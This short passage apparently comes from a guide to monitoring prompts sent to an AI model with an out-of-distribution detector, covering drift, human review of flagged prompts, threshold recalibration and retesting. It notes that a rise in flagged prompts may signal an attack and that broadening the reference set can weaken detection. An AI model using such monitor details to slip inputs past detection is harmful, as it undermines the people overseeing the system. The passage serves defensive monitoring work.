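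Incoming traffic can change while the model stays the same. A rise in the share of flagged prompts could come from new harmless uses or from an attack, so someone has to read a sample of the flagged prompts before adding any to the reference set. The developer should split prompts from uses confirmed as harmless between the reference set and the calibration set, then recompute the threshold. The tests on OOD prompts should also be repeated, because a broader reference set may make some OOD prompts harder to detect.
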